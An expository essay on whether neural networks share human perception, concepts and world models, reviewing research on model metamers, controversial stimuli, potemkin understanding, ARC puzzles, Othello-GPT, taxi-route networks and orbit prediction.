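Metamers from the early stages of a network closely resembled the original photographs, and people recognised most of them. Recognition fell at later stages and was close to chance at the last ones, where many metamers looked like noise. This happened with all ten standard image networks in the main experiments, including five trained on especially large datasets, and with two networks that recognise spoken words. For the speech networks, people listened to the metamers and tried to identify a word from a list of 793. Metamers from late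 stages sounded like noise.

Training with labels and reliance on texture do not explain why people find the metamers hard to recognise. Metamers from four networks trained without labels were also hard to recognise, as were those from networks trained on repainted photographs to make them rely less on texture. Adversarial training made the metamers much easier to recognise, but those from late stages of the networks were still harder to recognise than ordinary photographs. Resistance to attack did not itself explain the improvement. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more resistant ones did not have significantly more recognisable metamers. Two modified versions of AlexNet were about equally hard to fool, but one had much more recognisable metamers. That version filters out fine detail before shrinking an image, so that the detail can't turn into false patterns.

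### Quirks of single networks

Feather and colleagues tested whether people fail to recognise a network's metamers because networks process images in a shared way that differs from people's. They gave each network's metamers to the other networks. Like people, the other networks generally failed to recognise metamers from the late stages of a standard ResNet-50. Across 219 stages of image networks, metamers that were easier for people to recognise were also easier for other networks.

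Much of what a network ignores is therefore peculiar to that network, whereas the usual adversarial examples often fool several networks. This complicates the contrast between human and machine vision, because networks can differ from each other, as well as from people, in what they ignore. Adversarial training seems to help by removing some of these peculiarities.

Perhaps each person has peculiarities of this kind too. Nobody can check directly, because generating a metamer requires measuring the activity of the whole system and calculating how each pixel affects it. Feather and colleagues doubt that these peculiarities are inevitable in recognition, because changes to training and design reduced them in networks, but that result doesn't show that people have fewer of them. *MAME* describes a way to search for metamers using people's own responses, which could eventually provide some evidence.

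### Controversial stimuli

Networks that differ greatly may still give the same answers on ordinary photographs, so it is hard to tell which is most like a person. In 2020 Tal Golan, Prashant Raju and Nikolaus Kriegeskorte generated *controversial stimuli*, pictures that networks classify differently. Their program adjusted an image until one network classified it with high confidence as, for example, a 3 and another as a 7. People then judged how likely the image was to show each digit. If they see a 7, the first network has failed as a model of human vision, at least for that image.

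A controversial stimulus is an image that two networks classify differently. Unlike an adversarial example, it doesn't need a correct answer, because at least one of the networks must differ from people. Golan and colleagues used handwritten digits and small photographs of objects. On both, the networks that best matched people's judgments had learned something about what images in general look like, whereas the others had learned only to assign labels. The best network for digits reconstructs the image as each digit in turn and compares the results. None of the networks fully explained people's judgments.

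Reznik and colleagues also made controversial stimuli, in their case pictures meant to make adversarially trained networks disagree with each other. A program searches for such pictures, so a network's score on them doesn't indicate how often it agrees with people about ordinary photographs.

### The right score for the wrong reason

In 2022 the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argued that high scores on this kind of comparison are weak evidence that networks see as people do. A network may predict people's judgments or brain activity well, but many features occur together in ordinary photographs, and most of the datasets don't test which of them produce the match.

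Suppose one system sorts things only by whether they are alive, and another only by whether they are furry. A researcher compares them using a dog, a wolf, a bus and a car. Both systems treat the dog and the wolf as alike, the bus and the car as alike, and every other pair as different, so their similarity tables are identical, with a correlation of 1. The researcher then adds a dolphin, which is alive but not furry, and a teddy bear, which is furry but not alive. The correlation falls to −0.11, although neither system has changed, because the new objects separate two features that always went together in the first four.

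Bowers and colleagues therefore want researchers to change one feature at a time and see whether people and networks respond alike, as psychologists have long done with people. They say networks explain almost none of the findings from such experiments. Baker and Elder's experiment is an example, in which rearranging animal silhouettes made them harder for people to recognise but not for networks.

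The article drew 29 commentaries. Golan, Kriegeskorte and others replied that deep networks are a language for stating many different hypotheses. On this view, a failed experiment counts against one particular network, with its design and training, and researchers can then build another. James DiCarlo and colleagues defended shared benchmarks because they require a model to start from actual images and make predictions that anyone can compare.

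Both replies are reasonable, but neither removes the problem of features that occur together. A benchmark avoids this problem only if it includes stimuli that separate those features. If researchers can always answer a failure by building another network, a good score for one network is weak evidence about deep networks in general.

The claim that networks explain almost none of the psychological findings is probably too strong. In 2021 Georgin Jacob and colleagues restated well-known effects in human perception as comparisons between distances, so they could test for them in a network's representations. For example, people find an object more similar to its left-right mirror image than to its top-bottom one. In networks trained to recognise objects, an object's representation was also closer to that of its left-right mirror image. These networks also showed the Thatcher effect, in which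 people find upside-down eyes and mouth grotesque in an upright face but hardly notice them when the whole face is upside down.

The trained networks lacked other effects seen in people. They didn't process three-dimensional shape as people do, or treat a partly hidden object as continuing behind whatever covers it. People also usually notice the overall shape of a figure before its small parts. Untrained networks with random weights had a similar preference for overall shape, but training them to recognise objects removed it. So a network that shares one of these effects with people may not share another.

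Researchers can also choose which layer of a network to compare with people. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* found that networks with quite different designs could match people well, but at different depths. The best match was in the last layer of every convolutional network, but in the middle of vision transformers trained on pictures with text. If researchers choose the layer after seeing which one matches best, a good match is partly a product of that search, as it is in comparisons between networks.

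### High scores and unrecognisable metamers

Several of the networks whose metamers looked like noise were among the best available models of the brain. Three of the first five image networks that Feather and colleagues tested ranked first, second and fourth on Brain-Score at the time. Across 26 networks, a network's score for predicting activity in the brain's visual areas had no statistically significant correlation with how recognisable its metamers were.

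The two results are compatible because the tests use different images. Suppose that in ordinary photographs every animal has both fur and the outline of an animal, and every vehicle has neither. A network that detects only fur will produce the same similarity table as a person who goes by outline. To generate a metamer of a dog, a program starts with noise and adjusts it until the fur detector responds as it did to the dog. The procedure doesn't require an outline, so the result could be a patch of fur, or speckles that set off the detector without looking like fur. A person would not see a dog in either image, even though the network responds as it did to the dog. The similarity comparison couldn't reveal this difference because none of its photographs had fur without an animal.

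A network can pass the metamer test without resembling a person. A program that copied its input would discard nothing, so its only metamer of a dog photograph would be the photograph itself, which anyone can recognise. Feather and colleagues accept this, and they also warn against reading too much into a failure. A network whose metamers look like noise might use some of the features that people use, but not enough of them for a person to recognise the object. The failure does show that all the features the network retains at that stage can be present in an image where people see nothing they recognise.

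## Explaining a concept and being able to use it

Having a concept, in the sense used here, means being able to use it in several ways, and judging similarity is one of them. Someone who has the concept of a haiku can usually define it, pick out the haikus in a pile of poems, write a new one, and apply the idea in an unfamiliar setting, such as a language they are still learning.

In people, the parts of understanding a concept tend to go together, so an examiner can test a few and assume the rest. Language models sometimes have one part without another. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, where alternate lines rhyme, but failed to produce a rhyme when writing in it. When asked, it recognised that its words didn't rhyme. The researchers call this *potemkin understanding*,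 after the sham villages that Goodfellow and colleagues also alluded to when they criticised image classifiers.

### Why a short exam works for people

An exam covers a tiny fraction of the possible questions about a concept, so it needs some justification. Mancoridis and colleagues give one in formal terms. Let $\mathcal{X}$ be all the pieces of text that are relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and possible examples. An *interpretation* of the concept is a function $f$ that gives each piece of text a 1 if it is a valid use and a 0 if it isn't. One interpretation, $f^*$, is correct. The set $\mathcal{F}_h$ contains every interpretation that people actually have, right or wrong. A *keystone* is a minimal set of questions $S$ such that

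$$f \in \mathcal{F}_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \ \text{ for all } x \in S \quad \Longrightarrow \quad f = f^*$$

In other words, nobody can get all of $S$ right without having the correct interpretation.

Short exams are possible because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. In the researchers' example, someone believes that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables instead of 5, 7 and 5. Every haiku this person writes will be wrong in the same way, so a single one reveals the mistake. The table adds two invented misunderstandings and shows how someone with each would answer the question "Is this a haiku?"

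| Reading of "haiku" | 5-7-5 poem | 5-8-5 poem | 4-7-5 poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes | No | No |
| A person's mistake: 5-8-5 | No | Yes | No |
| A person's mistake: any three lines | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A machine's mistake: three lines, seven syllables in the middle | Yes | No | Yes |

If people only ever make the two mistakes in the table, the 5-8-5 poem is enough to test whether a person understands the concept, because only someone with the correct reading rejects it. The machine also rejects it, but then wrongly accepts the 4-7-5 poem. The test misses this mistake because its author designed it to catch the ones people make.

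Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that exams for people are valid for language models if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do, $\mathcal{F}_l = \mathcal{F}_h$. (It would be enough for models to have no misunderstandings that people lack.) Without that assumption, a high score still predicts a high score on similar questions, but it doesn't show that the model can use the concept in other ways, which is what people usually want to know when they hear that a model has passed an exam.

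### Defining, sorting, writing and editing

The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The models defined these concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model got a definition right, it had to tell examples from non-examples, write a new example under set conditions (such as including the word "gravity"), and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept.

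The study reports a "potemkin rate" of 0.55 for sorting examples and 0.40 each for writing and editing, but these figures are on different scales. Guessing gets half the sorting questions right, so the researchers doubled the error rate for sorting so that a score of 1 would mean chance performance. The models got about 27% of the sorting questions wrong and failed 40% of the writing and editing tasks.

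A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, argues that the doubling inflates the numbers. It then halves all three rates, although the researchers had doubled only one, so it understates the errors in writing and editing. Its better objection is that the study has no human baseline. Students memorise definitions to pass exams, and some people can define a thing but can't give an example of it.

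Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that no one who understood the concept would make, but they selected the examples for that reason. Some of their other tasks would trouble a good student, such as constructing a three-by-three game with no repeated payoffs and an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (outcomes in which no player can gain without another losing). Two models failed every writing task in game theory, while no model failed more than 27% of those on psychological biases. A model that can illustrate the sunk cost fallacy but gets a payoff table wrong may just be bad at payoff tables. In the task of classifying biases in Reddit posts, the correct answer was the majority vote of three psychologists, and a reasonable person might sometimes agree with the minority.

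The post's author nevertheless guesses that people would make fewer errors than the models, which is probably right. The researchers also partly addressed the complaint that a definition is too easy a test by simulating longer exams, which required several correct sorting answers as well as the definition. Passing a longer exam made a model only modestly more likely to get ten further questions right.

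### Whether a model agrees with itself

The person who believes in 5-8-5 haikus is wrong but consistent. To find out whether models are consistent too, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine of them write examples and non-examples of each concept, then judge their own work in a separate query. GPT-4o disagreed with itself 32% of the time, where random answers would give 50%. The average was 11%. For o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before answering, it was about 2%. (The published "incoherence" scores are double these figures.)

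DeepSeek-R1 still made many mistakes by the researchers' standards. It never contradicted itself about psychological biases, yet it disagreed with the psychologists on 41% of the sorting questions about them. Perhaps it interpreted these concepts consistently, but differently from the experts. But it is also much easier to recognise a bias in one's own textbook example than in a stranger's account of an argument, which could explain the difference.

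Incoherence is a problem for the formal framework, which assumes that an interpretation gives every piece of text one fixed answer. GPT-4o might write a pair of words as a slant rhyme and later deny that they are one. It then has no single interpretation $f$ to compare with the correct one, $f^*$, so it isn't misreading the concept the way a person does who thinks a haiku has a 5-8-5 syllable pattern.

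The researchers also ran an automated test in which models wrote questions related to exam questions they had answered correctly, produced both correct and deliberately flawed answers, and then graded them. The grades differed from the expected ones about 31% of the time. The researchers call this a lower bound on potemkin understanding, because a model may also mark its own mistakes as correct. But the procedure counts a careless grading error as a failure to understand the concept.

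### Right answers and the rules behind them

A model may have read thousands of definitions of a haiku, but in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the computer scientist François Chollet published in 2019, the solver has to work out the rule for each puzzle. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver applies the same change to a new grid. In 2023 Arseny Moskvichev, Victor Odouard and Melanie Mitchell introduced ConceptARC, a set of easier puzzles built around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". Each concept appears in ten puzzles with three test grids apiece, so a trick that works for one puzzle shouldn't work for the rest. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev, 2023) reported that GPT-4 did far worse than people on these puzzles, and that the version that took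 images did even worse.

Two years later, the best model's score had caught up with people's. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave three models the grids as tables of numbers, with each number standing for a colour. OpenAI's o3 got up to 77% of the 480 test grids right, while people, who saw pictures, got 73%. But the researchers also had the models state their rules in words and checked each rule by hand.

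In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects, and Claude Sonnet 4 stated it correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead sorted the shapes by size, broke ties by colour number (an arbitrary code), and removed the first two. Its rule fitted every demonstration but led to a wrong answer. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude listed the numbers that appeared least often and chose the second smallest, which happened to be correct.

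A score based on answers alone gives full credit for Claude's lucky rule and none to a model that states the intended rule but fills in the grid wrongly. The table shows these outcomes separately, as percentages of all 480 grids, calculated from the study's results. All the models could run Python code.

| Model and input | Right answer, intended rule | Right answer, unintended rule | Wrong answer, intended rule | All right answers | All intended rules |
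|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, numbers | 55.0 | 15.8 | 2.3 | 75.6 | 57.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, numbers | 43.8 | 11.9 | 2.3 | 60.4 | 46.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, numbers | 44.2 | 5.2 | 13.3 | 55.0 | 57.5 |
| o3, pictures | 20.4 | 5.6 | 19.6 | 29.2 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, pictures | 4.6 | 0.2 | 19.0 | 5.8 | 23.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, pictures | 4.0 | 0.4 | 10.4 | 6.9 | 14.4 |

When the grids were given as numbers in text, o3's accuracy was 75.6%, 18 points higher than the rate at which it found the intended rule. When they were given as pictures, every model found the intended rule more often than it gave a right answer. The researchers say that accuracy can overestimate a model's abilities when the input is text, which is true of o3 and Gemini but not of Claude. With text, Claude stated the intended rule slightly more often than it gave a right answer, partly because it sometimes laid out a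 correct grid in the wrong format.

The model o3 gave the intended rule with 73% of its right answers. People did so with 91% of theirs, leaving out the fifth of their rules that the researchers couldn't classify. This comparison favours people, because they saw colours and had no colour numbers to exploit. Nobody has tested whether people would take similar shortcuts if they were given tables of numbers.

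The stated rules seem to be a fair guide to what the models did, since they matched the models' own grids in more than 90% of cases. But when the researchers ran some of the puzzles three times, a model's rule fell into the same class on all three runs only about 55% of the time.

Adding more test grids won't always expose an unintended rule. In a puzzle about overlapping shapes, Claude identified the bottom shape as the colour that filled the smallest share of the box around it. This rule worked for every test grid in the puzzle, but it would fail if the bottom shape were dense. Changing something that shouldn't matter is a better test. Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "!" and "?", and GPT-5.2's accuracy on the original ARC puzzles fell from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in another. Either the model had been exploiting the numbers, or it reads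 grids of punctuation less accurately.

The failures with pictures came largely from errors in perceiving the images. Models misjudged the size of a grid or put an object slightly out of place. Newer models still have trouble with tasks that require looking carefully. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), whose tasks include counting regions and tangled loops, GPT-5.5 scored highest of six models, at 10.6%, while three people averaged 96.1%.

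### Five uses of one rule

*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tests more recent models for potemkin understanding on 400 ARC puzzles. Mitchell lists this paper and the study of stated rules as forthcoming at NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. For each puzzle, a model had five tasks: write a program that carries out the rule, judge whether five pairs of grids follow it, make a new pair, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting one. The table gives the percentage of puzzles on which each model passed the ordinary test and the percentage on which it passed all five tasks.

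| Model | Ordinary test | All five uses | All five, if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1 | 58.2 | 40.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6 | 37.6 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2 | 46.6 | 34.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9 | 20.6 | 8.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4 | 38.6 | 20.1 |

Part of the large drop from the first column to the second is expected, because anyone is less likely to pass five tests than one. The last column multiplies a model's five success rates together, which gives how often it would pass all five if success at each were independent of the others. Every model did better than that, so success at one use of a rule is linked to some extent with success at the others. The ordinary test also ranks some models misleadingly. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest score on it but passed all five uses nearly twice as often as MiniMax M2.5.

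To test whether GPT-5.4 can really manage some uses of a concept but not others, the researchers took 20 puzzles on which it had already passed all five uses. At least one failure occurred in 25.5% of trials when they tested the five uses once each, and in 20.2% when they tested a single use five times. Most of the failures therefore look like ordinary unreliability. Without the task of making a new pair, the two rates are almost the same, at 15.0% and 14.4%.

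Beger, Yi and Mitchell put more weight on the models' contradictions. When a model had written a correct program but got another task wrong, the wrong answer agreed with the program only 21% of the time. Such low agreement is nearly inevitable, because a correct program will disagree with most wrong answers. The error rates are more informative. By the study's counts, models that had written a correct program misjudged 7% of the pairs, failed to make a valid new pair 16% of the time, and failed to work backwards 10% of the time. So 2026 models can still state a rule and then misapply it. These rates are well below the 27% to 40% for the earlier models, though grid puzzles and sonnets are too different for the comparison to measure progress.

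The models did much worse on 50 new puzzles that the team made by hand. Their scores on the ordinary test ranged from 17% to 64%, and none passed all five tests on more than 8% of the puzzles. People other than each puzzle's author had solved it in the ordinary way, but nobody measured how many people could pass all five tests, and anyone who can't program would fail at least one.

Some of the models' errors may also be reasonable answers, because a small set of demonstrations often fits more than one rule. Faulty marking affects other tests too. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts audited answers that six physics benchmarks had marked wrong and traced 63% of the cases to errors in the benchmarks.

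*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) measured reliability more directly by using more test grids. The team generated 1,600 new puzzles, each with ten test grids, for the 16 ConceptARC concepts, and tested only models with public weights. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%.

### A different concept, a partial one or none

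A model that passes some of these tests and fails others might have a different concept from ours, part of the same concept, or no concept at all. We would expect a different pattern of mistakes in each case.

If a model has a different concept, its mistakes should follow a rule of their own. Claude's rule about the least dense shape is one example. Another comes from PotARCin, in the task of working backwards to a starting grid. When GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a correct program but then gave a wrong starting grid, the grid fitted their own program 65% and 73% of the time, respectively. In these cases the models probably applied one rule consistently, but it differed from the official rule on unusual grids. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell describes AI as a form of "alien intelligence", and consistent rules that people wouldn't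 think of fit that description best.

Mondorf and colleagues tested whether Qwen3.5-27B internally represents puzzles with something in common as more similar than puzzles without it. At one of its middle layers, it did so 73% of the time for puzzles that share an operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, and 65% of the time for puzzles that share one of the 16 concepts, compared with 50% expected by chance. The model may therefore group the puzzles differently from their designers. But people might group them by operation too, and the researchers haven't shown that the model uses this grouping to solve anything.

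A model with a partial concept should succeed within some range and fail outside it. Mondorf and colleagues trained a small network from scratch on three examples of each puzzle, and it solved all ten test grids for only 2% of the puzzles. With 24 examples it did so for 58%, so it had probably learned only part of many rules from the smaller set. A concept can also be partial because the model lacks one of the abilities it involves. GPT-4o could explain the ABAB rhyme scheme and recognise a failed rhyme, but it couldn't reliably write lines that followed the scheme. Similarly, plenty of people can hear that a singer is out of tune but can't sing in tune themselves, and nobody says they lack the concept of being in tune.

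A model may not use the same skills as a person to answer a question, though. *Physics Knowledge in Frontier Models* (2025) tested models on questions about physical events and separately on the skills those questions seem to require. On two sets of questions, models that passed every test of the component skills were no more likely to get the full question right.

A model with no grasp of a concept could still repeat its definition, as someone might repeat a sentence in a language they don't speak, but it should do no better than chance at using the concept. The models in the 2025 study got about 27% of the sorting questions wrong, while guessing would have got 50% wrong. A complete lack of the concept therefore can't be the general explanation for their mistakes, although it may be true of some models and some concepts.

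Much of the evidence fits the simpler explanation that a model has the concept but applies it unreliably. Repeating one kind of test exposed almost as many of GPT-5.4's failures as varying the test did. Models are also poor at detecting their own errors. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) tested models on unfamiliar laws of physics, such as force equals mass times velocity. In 22 of the 30 trials where a model made an error, the model then reported none.

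Researchers can tell an unreliable model from one with a different concept by asking the same question many times. Random slips will appear in only some of the answers, while a different concept will produce the same wrong answer each time. An exam written for people can still assess an unreliable model if it has enough questions. But a model with a different concept could get every question right, because the examiner chose the questions to catch the mistakes that people make.

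## Whether a network has an internal model of its domain

A taxi driver who knows how a city's streets connect can find a way round a closed road, but one who has only memorised a few hundred routes can't. A passenger may not notice the difference while every road is open.

The first driver has something like a *world model*, an internal structure that mirrors the states and rules of a domain and that a system uses to answer questions about it. Here the states are the places where the taxi could be, and the rules determine where each turn leads. A system without a world model can still do well by using rules of thumb that each work reliably in some familiar range of cases. A language model that states a rule and then misapplies it might have a world model that it uses unreliably, or it might have only rules of thumb.

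A program can do well on some tests with only a rule of thumb. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, imagine a version of Connect Four in which players drop disks into seven columns until the grid is full, and the only illegal move is to choose a full column. If the grid has 1,000 rows, no column is full in more than 99% of the possible positions. A program that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, will therefore score almost perfectly on a test that only checks whether its moves are legal.

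### Looking inside and checking for consistency

Researchers can look for a world model in a network's internal activity or in its behaviour. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the internal approach with a crow that overhears people playing the board game Othello and calls out moves, nearly all of them legal. The players find two kinds of seed on its perch, arranged in a grid that exactly matches the current position, so the crow seems to be keeping track of the game. To test this, they could move one seed and check whether the crow's next calls fit the altered grid.

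Training a *probe* on a network is the equivalent of finding the seeds. A probe is a small separate program that predicts some fact, such as the colour of the disc on a square, from the network's internal activity. A successful probe isn't conclusive evidence of an internal model. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, a flexible probe may work out the board for itself from traces of the moves. The network might also carry the information without using it. Researchers therefore alter the activity until the probe's prediction changes, which is like moving a seed, and check whether the network's answers change to match.

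The behavioural approach doesn't require access to the network's internals. If a system's answers depend on one underlying set of states, two histories that lead to the same state should allow the same continuations. For example, two taxis that reach the same corner by different routes can continue along the same streets.

### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so a list of past moves doesn't directly show which moves are legal.

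Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as A4 or H6. The data didn't indicate that there was a board, that A4 is next to B4, or that discs have colours. After training, the network's first choice of next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. Memorising games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when Li and colleagues removed every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves and retrained the network.

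They then trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Simple probes, which can only add up weighted values, got at least 20% of the squares wrong. A more flexible probe got 1.7% wrong at the best layer. The flexible probe got about 26% wrong on a copy of the network with random weights, so its higher accuracy on the trained network depended on something that network had learned.

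In 1,000 positions, Li and colleagues then picked a square and adjusted the network's activity until the probe reported a different state for it. In one example, the next layer restored the original colour, so they had to repeat the adjustment layer after layer. They compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each illegal move it included and each legal move it missed as an error. The network's original predictions averaged 2.68 errors, and its predictions after the adjustment averaged 0.12. In another 1,000 tests, using boards that could never occur in a real game, the average after adjustment was 0.06.

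The simple probes had failed because of the categories the researchers chose. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, had simple probes classify the squares as "mine", "yours" or empty, relative to the player whose turn it was. Accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6%. They could also change a disc's owner by adding a fixed list of values to each layer's activity, after which the network's predicted moves averaged 0.10 errors. The network had been tracking the board, but not in terms of black and white, as most people would describe it. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a network has no world model.

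*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports that seven language models trained on the same Othello data learned very similar features for the board.

### Local rules

Nanda and colleagues found that the usual account of how OthelloGPT finds legal moves is incomplete. In that account, which *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises, the network first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to find the legal moves. But from about the thirtieth move, halfway through the game, the network often has the right list of legal moves at an earlier layer than a correct representation of the board. This becomes more common towards the end, when few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves, so the network may be able to find the moves with a simpler method. Altering its representation of the board still changes its predictions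 late in the game, so it continues to use the board as well.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) points to evidence that the network updates the board using a large collection of narrow rules. One of them applies when a disc has just been placed on A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4. It pushes the network towards marking B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This is a sensible guess, because a move at A4 often flips discs along that row. But the move may have flipped discs only in another direction, in which case other rules have to correct the mistake. The rule is also useless anywhere else on the board, whereas a person learns a single rule about trapped discs and applies it to every line.

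Othello-GPT therefore has an accurate representation of the board and uses it, so it has at least the states of a world model. It has the rules only as a patchwork, perhaps partly because of its design. A person updates the board after every move, but Nanda and colleagues point out that Othello-GPT would need about 60 layers to do this for a whole game, and it has eight. It has to use another method, and applying many local rules in parallel is one method that fits that limit.

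### A map of Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues developed their consistency tests using the start and end points of real taxi journeys in New York. They generated directions between these points on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections, then trained three networks to predict the next direction. One network learned from the shortest routes, one from routes that were shortest after the researchers randomly varied street lengths to imitate traffic, and one from random wandering.

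The networks were good at navigation. Between 96% and 99% of their routes between new pairs of places were possible, and 97% of those from the first network were the shortest available. Probes could also usually identify the taxi's current intersection from the networks' activity.

A state in this domain consists of the taxi's current intersection and its destination. The *compression* test takes two routes that lead to the same state and checks whether the network allows the same continuations after both. The *distinction* test takes routes that lead to different states, finds the shortest continuations possible from one state but not the other, and checks whether the network makes the same distinction. Precision is the share of the network's distinctions that are real, and recall is the share of real distinctions that it makes. All figures are percentages.

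| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction (precision) | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100 | 91 | 10 | 35 | 20 |
| Shortest with traffic | 100 | 92 | 5 | 37 | 24 |
| Random wandering | 100 | 99 | 50 | 99 | 100 |

The first network treated two routes to the same state alike only 10% of the time. This test is strict, because a pair fails if the network allows even one continuation after one route but not after the other. A network allows a continuation if it gives every turn in it a probability above 1%. The low distinction scores of the first two networks are partly a result of their training. They were trained on the routes of drivers travelling efficiently, which gave them little incentive to assign any probability to legal but pointless turns. That explanation doesn't apply to the third network, which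 still failed half of the compression tests.

To examine the inconsistencies, the researchers had a program reconstruct the street map implied by the third network's directions. The program used real streets wherever it could and added a new one only when a route couldn't otherwise be drawn. The resulting map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. As a control, the researchers randomly changed directions in correct routes, as often as the network made errors. The map from those routes was much closer to the real Manhattan. Random slips therefore don't explain the network's map, though they do explain many of the contradictions that language models produce on grid puzzles.

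The networks' weakness became obvious when Vafa and colleagues introduced detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal turn from which the destination could still be reached. The table shows the percentage of routes that were still valid.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | Shortest routes | Random wandering |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99 | 99 |
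| 1% | 69 | 99 |
| 10% | 8 | 100 |
| 50% | 0 | 97 |
| 75% | 0 | 74 |

The training examples for the first network averaged about 40 symbols. At a rate of 1%, roughly a third of routes that long would contain a detour, and about a third of the routes failed. A single detour therefore seems to have been enough to ruin most routes that contained one.

The network trained on random wandering coped far better with detours, despite its strange map, probably because wandering taxis end up everywhere, including places where no efficient driver would go. It was also much larger than the first network and had 91 million training routes, against 2.9 million. But size and data alone don't seem to explain the difference, because the network trained on traffic-adjusted routes was just as large, had 31 million routes, and did even worse with random detours than the first. Similarly, a version of Othello-GPT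 trained on random games passed the consistency tests and could handle unexpected moves, whereas one trained on championship games could do neither.

Vafa and colleagues also gave language models puzzles about how three people were seated. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the answer. But when two sets of clues left the same seatings possible, its answers about which further clues could be added were consistent only 21% of the time. Beger, Yi and Mitchell tested newer models from 2026 on grid puzzles and found them more consistent, though not completely so.

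### Kepler and Newton

Johannes Kepler worked out in the seventeenth century that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict where they would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that depends on the masses of the two bodies and the distance $r$ between them:

$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) investigated whether a network trained to predict orbits would learn Newton's law, which also applies to problems that have nothing to do with orbits. They trained the network on ten million simulated solar systems, and its predictions for new ones were almost perfect.

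Their test assumes that a network that already represents masses, distances and velocities should need only a few examples to learn any quantity that depends on them in a simple way. The researchers gave the network 1% of the true forces on the planets in our solar system and trained it to predict the rest. It did badly. They then trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. For five samples of solar systems, the search found five different formulas, all nonsense. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't include the distance. When the researchers replaced the network with a program that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law every time.

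Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it builds a different law for each sample. The formulas are good evidence that the network had no usable version of Newton's law, but much weaker evidence that it had five other laws. The search always returns a formula, so if the network's predictions were simply poor, we would expect the search to fit their errors with a different odd formula each time.

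*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. The original study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word. At the start of training, the network's representations of two neighbouring bins were no more alike than those of two bins at opposite ends of the solar system, and it never fully learned their order. Without accurate positions, it couldn't calculate distances, let alone forces.

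Liu and colleagues gave new networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training to stop small errors from building up. They then varied how many past positions a network could use. With 100 positions, probes could read the dimensions of the ellipse from the network's activity with a score of 0.998, where 1 is a perfect fit, but scored about 0.9 for the forces. With only two positions, the probes read the forces better than the dimensions, scoring 0.999 for the forces.

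A little mathematics shows why two positions lead to forces. If $r_i$ is the planet's position at step $i$, $\Delta t$ the time between steps and $a_i$ the acceleration, then for short steps

$$r_{i+1} \approx 2r_i - r_{i-1} + a_i\,(\Delta t)^2$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, so the network only has to work out the acceleration, which is proportional to the force. The researchers didn't build in Newton's law, but they left the network with little else to learn. Their evidence also comes from probes, which can show that the network's activity contains information about the forces but not that the network uses it.

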